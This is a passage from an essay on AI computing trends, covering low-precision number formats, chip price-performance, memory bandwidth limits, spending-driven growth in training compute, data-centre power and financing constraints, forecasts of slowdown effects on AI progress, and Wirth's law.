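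|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 336 billion | 4.2× |
| 16-bit speed | 1 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s | 4× |
| 8-bit speed | 2 petaFLOP/s | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 8.8× |
| 4-bit speed | no 4-bit format | 35 petaFLOP/s | |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.6× |
| Connection to other GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3× |

At 16 bits, speed rose no faster than the number of transistors. Speed rose more at 8 bits because designers gave more of the chip to arithmetic on short numbers. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed on the H100 and more than quadruples it on Rubin.

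### What a dollar buys

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on price-performance rather than on the speed of a single chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much performance buyers received for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × bits per number × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold).

Epoch AI found that inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year across 24 types of chip, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, a little faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law.

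The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The period contains just one such switch, so the 90% interval is a poor guide to how large the next one will be. But a longer comparison, over nine years, also gives an average of 49% a year. Blackwell's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective.

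Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed only by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gains nothing on this measure. This makes the estimate more conservative than Dally's, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of short numbers. By the same measure, Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 in its short formats but only four times as fast at 16 bits.

The speeds are also theoretical peaks, which real programs don't reach, and the prices include profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in the chips.

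By these figures, $1,000 worth of AI chips could perform about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers at the end of 2025, close to the 10^14 that Moravec had expected in the 2020s. His forecast was about right for the chip alone, and his $1,000 in 1998 is equivalent to roughly $2,000 now, which leaves some money for the rest of the computer. Chips this cheap per operation cost tens of thousands of dollars each, but that matters little to a company running many AI systems.

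Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, but it bought less than a hundredth of that. If the amount $1,000 buys grows by 49% a year, it will reach 10^16 in about 2037, when Kurzweil expected that much computation to cost one cent. Counting 4-bit operations instead would make the date three or four years earlier.

### How short numbers can get

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Training is already difficult at 4 bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To fit these values to the data, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number.

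Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. It did about three percentage points worse on coding, and its loss, the error in predicting the next token, ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

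Training failed when Nvidia used 4 bits in every linear layer, where most of the matrix multiplication happens. The company recommends keeping about 15% of the layers in a longer format. On the GB300, 4-bit multiplication is six times as fast as 16-bit. If the layers kept at 16 bits do 15% of the arithmetic, Amdahl's formula gives a total speedup of at most

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/6) ≈ 3.4.

A year of better methods has not removed this requirement. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best techniques from several research groups and tested them on models with 8 and 30 billion weights. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the final loss was within about 1.2% of the loss from full 16-bit training for the smaller model and 0.8% for the larger. With every layer in 4 bits, training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens.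 Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so promising results from short experiments may not hold in longer ones.

Researchers disagree about whether larger training runs will need longer numbers. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that they will. In their formula, the loss has three parts:

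loss = (error that shrinks with more weights and data) + (lasting error from rounding) + (error that no model can avoid).

As a training run grows, the first part shrinks and rounding error makes up a larger share of what remains, so using more bits becomes worthwhile. The formula was fitted to models with at most 0.9 billion weights, so applying it to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

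*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports more encouraging results from Nvidia's largest 4-bit training run. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, the company copied the model and continued training the copy in 16 bits. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4% lower than the 4-bit model's. But each test lasted only 74 billion tokens, so the results show how much a late switch helps rather than how good the model would have been with 16-bit training from the start.

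Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the two versions of a released model on many tests. Both scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The 4-bit version scored about one percentage point lower on difficult science questions and two lower on command-line tasks.

Even shorter formats may work for some purposes. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that models with 2-bit or 3-bit weights often beat 4-bit ones, because a developer can use the saved bits for more weights, but accuracy fell badly at 1 bit. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) put the most cost-effective range for training at 4 to 8 bits. Even if 1-bit training worked perfectly and each halving of the number of bits doubled the speed, the remaining gain would be fourfold, compared with 32-fold since 2012.

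### Specialised designs still need transistors

The other gains in Dally's list are also running out. Once overhead is only 16% of a matrix instruction's energy, eliminating it would improve efficiency by at most a factor of 1.2. In 2024 Dally expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving less data. That equals a little under six years of growth at 49% a year, and Epoch AI's measure would exclude the part that comes from shorter numbers.

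Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, had already argued that specialisation can't replace better transistors for long. Using data on 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs, they estimated how much faster a chip should be because it has more and better transistors. They then divided the actual improvement by this estimate and credited the remainder to design. Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold per unit of area, with better transistors explaining a factor of 307 and design only about 1.7. The fastest video-decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the slowest, but its design made slightly worse use of each transistor.

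They attribute this to the limited number of good ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a chip. The first specialised design gains a lot over a general-purpose processor, and later ones mostly copy it with more transistors. In an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, they called the gains from optimisation "non-recurring".

This fits Bitcoin mining better than AI, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledged when they noted that designs for deep learning were still improving. A Bitcoin chip has to calculate one fixed function exactly, so its designer can't shorten the numbers. AI developers can change the network to suit the chip, and have done so repeatedly. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also expected transistors to stop improving at 5 nanometres, which was too early. Still, the 16-bit speeds of the H100 and Rubin seem to fit their pattern closely, rising in step with the number of transistors.

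*Defying Moore*, an article on chips for deep learning, makes nearly the opposite case, that better transistors matter less than good design. It estimates what AI work would gain if a designer moved the same chip from a 12-nanometre node to a 3-nanometre one. Calculations limited by arithmetic would run 14.5 times as fast, since about 6.7 times as many units would fit and each would be about 2.2 times as fast. Calculations limited by memory bandwidth wouldn't speed up at all. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for bandwidth and 10% on other delays, the speedup is

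1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The article concludes that a well-designed 12-nanometre chip could outperform Nvidia's 5-nanometre H100. That design exists only in simulation, but the calculation shows why smaller transistors have added so little. Without better memory, this model would run less than four times as fast even if arithmetic took no time and there were no other delays.

### The cost of moving data

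In a conventional computer, the processor and the main memory are on separate chips, so numbers have to travel between them. Horowitz's 2014 paper *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* gives well-known estimates of the energy this takes, which Dally reproduces. The estimates are for 32-bit numbers and 45-nanometre chips.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two integers | 0.1 |
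| Multiply two floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read a number from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read a number from DRAM, the main memory | 640 |

Fetching one number from main memory takes as much energy as about 170 multiplications. Shorter numbers make this imbalance worse, because going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the energy of a multiplication about 16-fold but the amount of data to move only fourfold.

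Arithmetic has also sped up more than data transfer. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of DRAM grew 1.6-fold and that of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became 60,000 times as fast, memory 100 times and connections 30 times. The gap in growth was smaller from the A100 of 2020 to the B200, with 16-bit speed rising about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

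Whether the memory bottleneck slows a program depends on how often the program reuses each number it fetches. Gholami and colleagues measure reuse by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read from memory. Training has a high intensity because the chip can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once. When a language model generates text, it produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights it uses and performs only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is low.

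Generating text for a single user with 8-bit weights takes two operations per byte of weights read. An H100 can do almost 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Operators avoid this waste by serving many users together, so that each weight is read once for all of them. The H100 needs about 300 users at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and Rubin needs about 450.

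Serving more users at once doesn't make the text appear faster for any of them. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and an H100 can read that about 49 times a second, so it can generate at most about 49 tokens per second for one user. Rubin could generate about 270. Over the same four years, the total number of tokens a chip could generate per second for a large enough group of users rose 8.8-fold.

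This difference matters for the speed explosion, in which AI researchers think faster on each new generation of chips. Arithmetic speed mostly determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run, while memory bandwidth largely determines how fast each one thinks. Operators can speed up one copy of a model by splitting it across several GPUs that read their shares of the weights simultaneously, but the GPUs then have to exchange results at every layer for every token, and each exchange adds delay.

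Memory bandwidth is also getting cheaper more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew only 5.6% a year, doubling in almost 13 years. Bandwidth per watt grew 19% a year, compared with 55% for 16-bit arithmetic.

### Ways around the memory bottleneck

Chip makers' main answer so far is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies placed next to the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. Ma and Patterson (2026) show in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the bandwidth of a stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, doubling about every three and a quarter years. GPUs have also gained bandwidth by using more stacks, from four on the V100 of 2017 to eight on Rubin. But taller stacks are harder to make. The price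 of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, even before the memory shortage of 2026, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper.

Flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, could provide more capacity. Ma and Patterson compare a proposed stack of flash with a stack of HBM. Both can deliver about 1,600 gigabytes per second, but the flash stack holds 512 gigabytes and the HBM stack holds 48. However, flash takes microseconds to respond and wears out after repeated writing. That is acceptable for a finished model's weights, which don't change, but not for the working data that the model updates with every token. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, studied systems that use flash for both. They found large benefits if the flash can be read as fast as HBM and manufacturers greatly improve its endurance. Flash would let fewer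 GPUs hold a large model, but it wouldn't make each GPU read memory faster.

A more radical approach is to put processors inside the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But memory manufacturing produces slow, power-hungry logic, and programmers have to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. For data centres, they prefer stacking separate memory and logic dies, which gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. The main problem with stacking is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool. However, generating text needs so little arithmetic that the logic can run slowly, which reduces the heat.

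Analogue computing would also keep the weights in place. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, the inputs arrive as voltages, and the currents add up to the result. Noise limits its accuracy, and converting the signals to and from digital form uses up part of the saving. In 2023, Dally considered analogue signals among other ways to represent numbers, but recommended a digital format based on logarithms.

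Reversible computing has a different weakness, which is that it mainly reduces the energy used for arithmetic. In Horowitz's figures, that is already a small part of the total whenever data come from main memory. Debenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing*, nonetheless estimated that computers of the time used only 100 to 10,000 times the thermal energy *kT* per operation. This suggests that conventional logic is much closer to its limit than it appeared from the earlier comparison of a switching event with Landauer's minimum. Neither analogue nor reversible computing is among the four research directions that Ma and Patterson recommend.

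Optical links are closer to widespread use. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch, part of the Rubin generation, has optical components in the same package as the switching chip, according to Hashrate Index. Optical links speed up connections between machines, which have lagged furthest behind arithmetic. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) estimates that network capacity grows 25% to 32% a year, while the arithmetic speed of a GPU grows 48%. Better connections would most help very large training runs, because they would raise the soft limit that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated.

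The fastest text generation in 2026 came from chips that keep the weights in SRAM, next to the arithmetic units. According to Hashrate Index, the Groq 3, which Nvidia sells alongside Rubin, has a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second, four times Rubin's. But it holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 1,000 of them. This capacity is hard to increase because SRAM gains little from new manufacturing nodes. Ma and Patterson point out that Groq and its competitor Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, both had to add external memory when language models outgrew their chips. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) treats such chips as a complement to GPUs, since the GPUs can read the user's input and the SRAM chips can generate the answer.

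Cerebras reports that its CS-4, introduced in August 2026, generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for a single user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights. That model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 270 tokens per second calculated for Rubin. The company doubled the wafer's stated speed and bandwidth without using smaller transistors. It kept the previous version's 5-nanometre silicon and improved the power supply and cooling so that the circuits could run faster, which presumably uses more electricity.

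## Growth in AI computing through spending, 2018 to 2026

The computing used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 1.5-fold. Developers make up most of the difference by spending more. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed a small, fixed budget in their forecasts, but a developer can train a model once and then run copies of it for millions of customers, which can justify spending billions of dollars. Higher spending can make computing grow faster than Moore's law for as long as developers can find the money, memory, electricity and building sites, and by 2026 they were having trouble with all four.

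### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated in November 2026 that training compute for the leading language models had grown 5× a year since 2020, a total factor of about 10,000. The yearly figure has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost of training grows about 3.5× a year. Each dollar must therefore buy

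5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

times as much computation every year. That is close to the 1.49× a year at which AI chips have gained performance per dollar since 2023. The two estimates cover different periods, so the match is only rough. Measured in doublings, training compute doubles about 2.3 times a year, and higher spending supplies 1.8 of those doublings.

Some of the extra spending pays for longer training rather than more chips. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened about 1.4× a year since 2020. If keeping the same chips busy for 40% longer costs 40% more, then spending on the chips in use at any one time grows 3.5/1.4, or 2.5×, a year. The full breakdown is

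5 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (more spent on chips at one time) × 1.43 (cheaper computation).

Over the longer period since 2018, growth in AI computing has also probably come mainly from larger clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest systems had passed 100,000 AI chips. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. The run used 4 × 10^25 operations, about 40% of the roughly 10^26 that those chips could have performed in that time at their peak 16-bit speed.

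Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

These rates diverge enormously over a decade.

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
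|---|---|---|
| Anything that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law | 1.41× | 32× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 54× |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | about 280,000× |
| Training compute | 5× | about 10 million× |

With a flat budget, a developer would have 54 times as much computing after ten years. Getting ten million times as much would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to about $28 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's current annual output. The fivefold trend therefore can't last another decade unless AI makes the world economy much larger or the price of computation falls much faster.

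### A growing share of the world's chips

A leading developer can get more computing by taking a larger share of chip production, even if that production grows slowly. Researchers count this computing in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing grew about fourfold each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI still had only 10% to 15% of the AI computing then in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half.

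This leaves room to grow for only a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total, and their computing grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. If chips keep gaining 49% a year in performance per dollar, spending must rise about 2.7× a year for the whole industry's computing to grow 4×. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030.

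Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown within the later period, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

Demand has pushed prices up. The hourly cost of renting the same model of GPU rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending grows about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. During a shortage, some of the added spending goes to higher prices rather than more computation.

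### Paying for the chips

Most of this money first passes through the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

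Spending has also grown faster than the cash that pays for it. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew only 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would equal operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, leaving the group with no free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending). Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

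Epoch AI's trend lines showed free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 for Alphabet and later that year for Meta, but the building boom had pushed both companies below zero by October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. A company with negative free cash flow can still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years, but it has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Alphabet had earlier raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

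So far, investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that funds Anthropic's expansion, much of it raised when the company's revenue was far smaller. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, then repays its lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

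Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but the loans rely heavily on guarantees from suppliers that also profit from the AI boom. The main guaranteed loan pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's own business could all weaken at once.

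### Memory, electricity and building time

The supply of memory limits how much AI computing money can buy. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins it to the processor, as the main limits on AI chip production. Only three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, which gives them unusual power over prices during a shortage, according to the investment bank Jefferies in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). By December 2026, supply agreements and AI orders had taken up about half of the available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

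Electricity is a problem of time more than cost. An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to about 1,700, so the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts. The 2024 study projected that a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. It expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves

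27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts.

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which could draw about 1 gigawatt for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028. The 2024 study gave a lower forecast for single sites, 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and predicted that developers would spread larger runs over several sites.

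It also estimated that the equipment to power the GPUs would cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs. Developers can therefore afford new power stations, but they may have to wait three to five years for them. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, avoided the wait at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

Waiting times grow with the size of the project, by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in computing. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that a developer could rent up to $30 million of computing almost immediately and take delivery of up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A very large data centre or power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four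 to five years.

These delays slow growth because investors fund a thousandfold expansion in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before paying for the next. The longer each stage takes, the more slowly they learn whether to continue. The article estimated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 if its growth continued, but around 2035 allowing for longer delays.

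The estimate is uncertain, and the article itself considers an added delay of only four months per tenfold increase plausible. xAI has also built faster than usual. It completed its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing at that site began in February 2025, and capacity reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents only 16 months later, in June 2026. The next record will take longer. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, up from the 1.5 million that Epoch AI credited to Colossus 2 in November 2026. That is a doubling time of about 11 months, while the record for computing capacity had been doubling every seven months.

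### Horinger and Colossus 2

If growth comes mainly from spending, a country with plenty of electricity might make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how difficult this is. China has abundant energy, but American export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced chip factories and memory.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the site's capacity. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to work out how much heat the equipment inside could give off, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to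 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The table compares this with Colossus 2. Power and cost for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the last two rows follow from the others.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 |
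| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 | 2.5 |
| H100-equivalents per million dollars | about 13 | about 31 | 2.5 |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, or about 5% on the higher November figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. More of the gap comes from the size of the site than from the efficiency of the chips, but Huawei would still have difficulty closing it with a bigger site. At Horinger's present efficiency, matching Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would take about 2.3 gigawatts and $88 billion. It would also take almost 1.5 million 910Cs, since each performs like about 0.76 of an H100. Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so it could not have supplied enough chips even if China could easily supply the electricity.

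Memory accounts for much of this shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Better chips therefore still matter a great deal when growth comes from spending, because they provide more computing per dollar and per megawatt.

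### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in serial steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

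It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Power would be the first limit and chip production the second. This roughly fits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work on moving data between GPUs, which found a soft limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on H100s. That limit grows with the square of the run's length, so it would be nearly 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a nine-month run.

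A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 400 times as much as Grok 4. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also put the room for further growth at about 10,000-fold in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Growth of 5× a year would use up that room in less than six years, compared with 23 years at 1.49× a year, the rate that better chips provide if spending stays flat.

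*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the same question, reaches a similar date by a different argument. It argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then, and that repeating this decade's growth would otherwise take until about 2050. Most of the 10,000-fold growth since 2020 came from higher spending, and a developer that has already gone from spending millions of dollars to billions would have to spend trillions to repeat that increase.

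Financial analysts expect spending to level off even sooner. The average forecasts in Vanguard's chart stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and their share of spending doesn't change, the computing power bought in 2030 would be about 3.6 times that bought in 2027, compared with nearly 16 times at the recent growth rate of 2.5× a year. These forecasts are weak evidence of a plateau, because the same kind of forecast badly underestimated spending in 2026. Even if spending stayed flat, total computing power would keep growing, because each year's new chips add to those already running.

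### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

The effect of slower growth in computing depends on how much AI capability relies on that growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the effect on the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled people an hour. The longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

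In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of computing *E*:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The constant *β* is positive, so a given percentage improvement gets harder to find as algorithms get better, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into growing *λ*/*β* times as fast. Suppose also that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and that a 1% increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by *e*%. Then

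growth rate of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research computing.

Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. With the paper's values of about 0.45 for *e* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as computing. A slowdown in computing has such a large effect because it both reduces training compute and slows the discovery of better algorithms.

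The three researchers tested whether *e* is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of computing differs, so if *e* is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. The evidence comes from only two families, and the researchers estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

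The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because progress towards them includes more years of slow growth. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

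Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model. If the workforce keeps growing at its recent pace of about 1.6× a year while growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that could do the researchers' work might add labour far faster than that. Their main model excludes a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption, since computing is its only input to better algorithms. The estimated delays therefore apply only as long as AI research needs ever more computing for experiments.

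## Wirth's law and measured gains in software efficiency

More computing power only helps if programs use it well, and many don't. Leitl complained to Yudkowsky in 1996 that bloated programs were using up the gains from better hardware. Wirth's law is the general claim that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up. Ordinary programs do often waste most of a computer's speed, sometimes running thousands of times slower than they could. In AI, however, the computing needed for a given result has fallen quickly for years, contrary to Wirth's law.

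### Wirth's plea

The law is named after Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the Pascal programming language. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser, who had written in a 1991 book that "software manages to outgrow hardware in size and sluggishness". Wirth restated this as a claim about the rates at which software slows down and hardware speeds up. He offered the law "with a touch of humor" and admitted that such general rules can be neither proved nor refuted.

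Wirth's evidence was mostly about the size of programs, and he didn't time any of them. Around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes and a compiler in 32 kilobytes. By 1995 program editors needed about 100 times as much, although they still did the simple job of inserting, deleting and moving text. Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought modern software would be unusable without such gains.

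Wirth blamed time pressure above all. The first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives later, so designers fix problems with quick additions and never go back to simplify. Vendors also accept almost any feature that customers ask for and build them all into one large program, so every customer pays for features that few use. Vendors can even profit from complexity, because customers who don't understand a product keep paying for support.

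Wirth's counterexample was Oberon, a complete system for workstations that he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote from scratch between 1986 and 1989. It had a file system, windows, networking, a compiler and editors, and its core took up less than 200 kilobytes. They saved space partly by limiting the basic system to text, with no icons or pictures. They also divided the system into modules. The computer loaded a module only when a user needed it and never kept two copies in memory.

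Two skilled people built Oberon, a small, useful system, which shows that much of the bulk of other systems was optional, but not how quickly software was slowing down. Oberon lacked features that many customers wanted, though Wirth considered them merely "cute".

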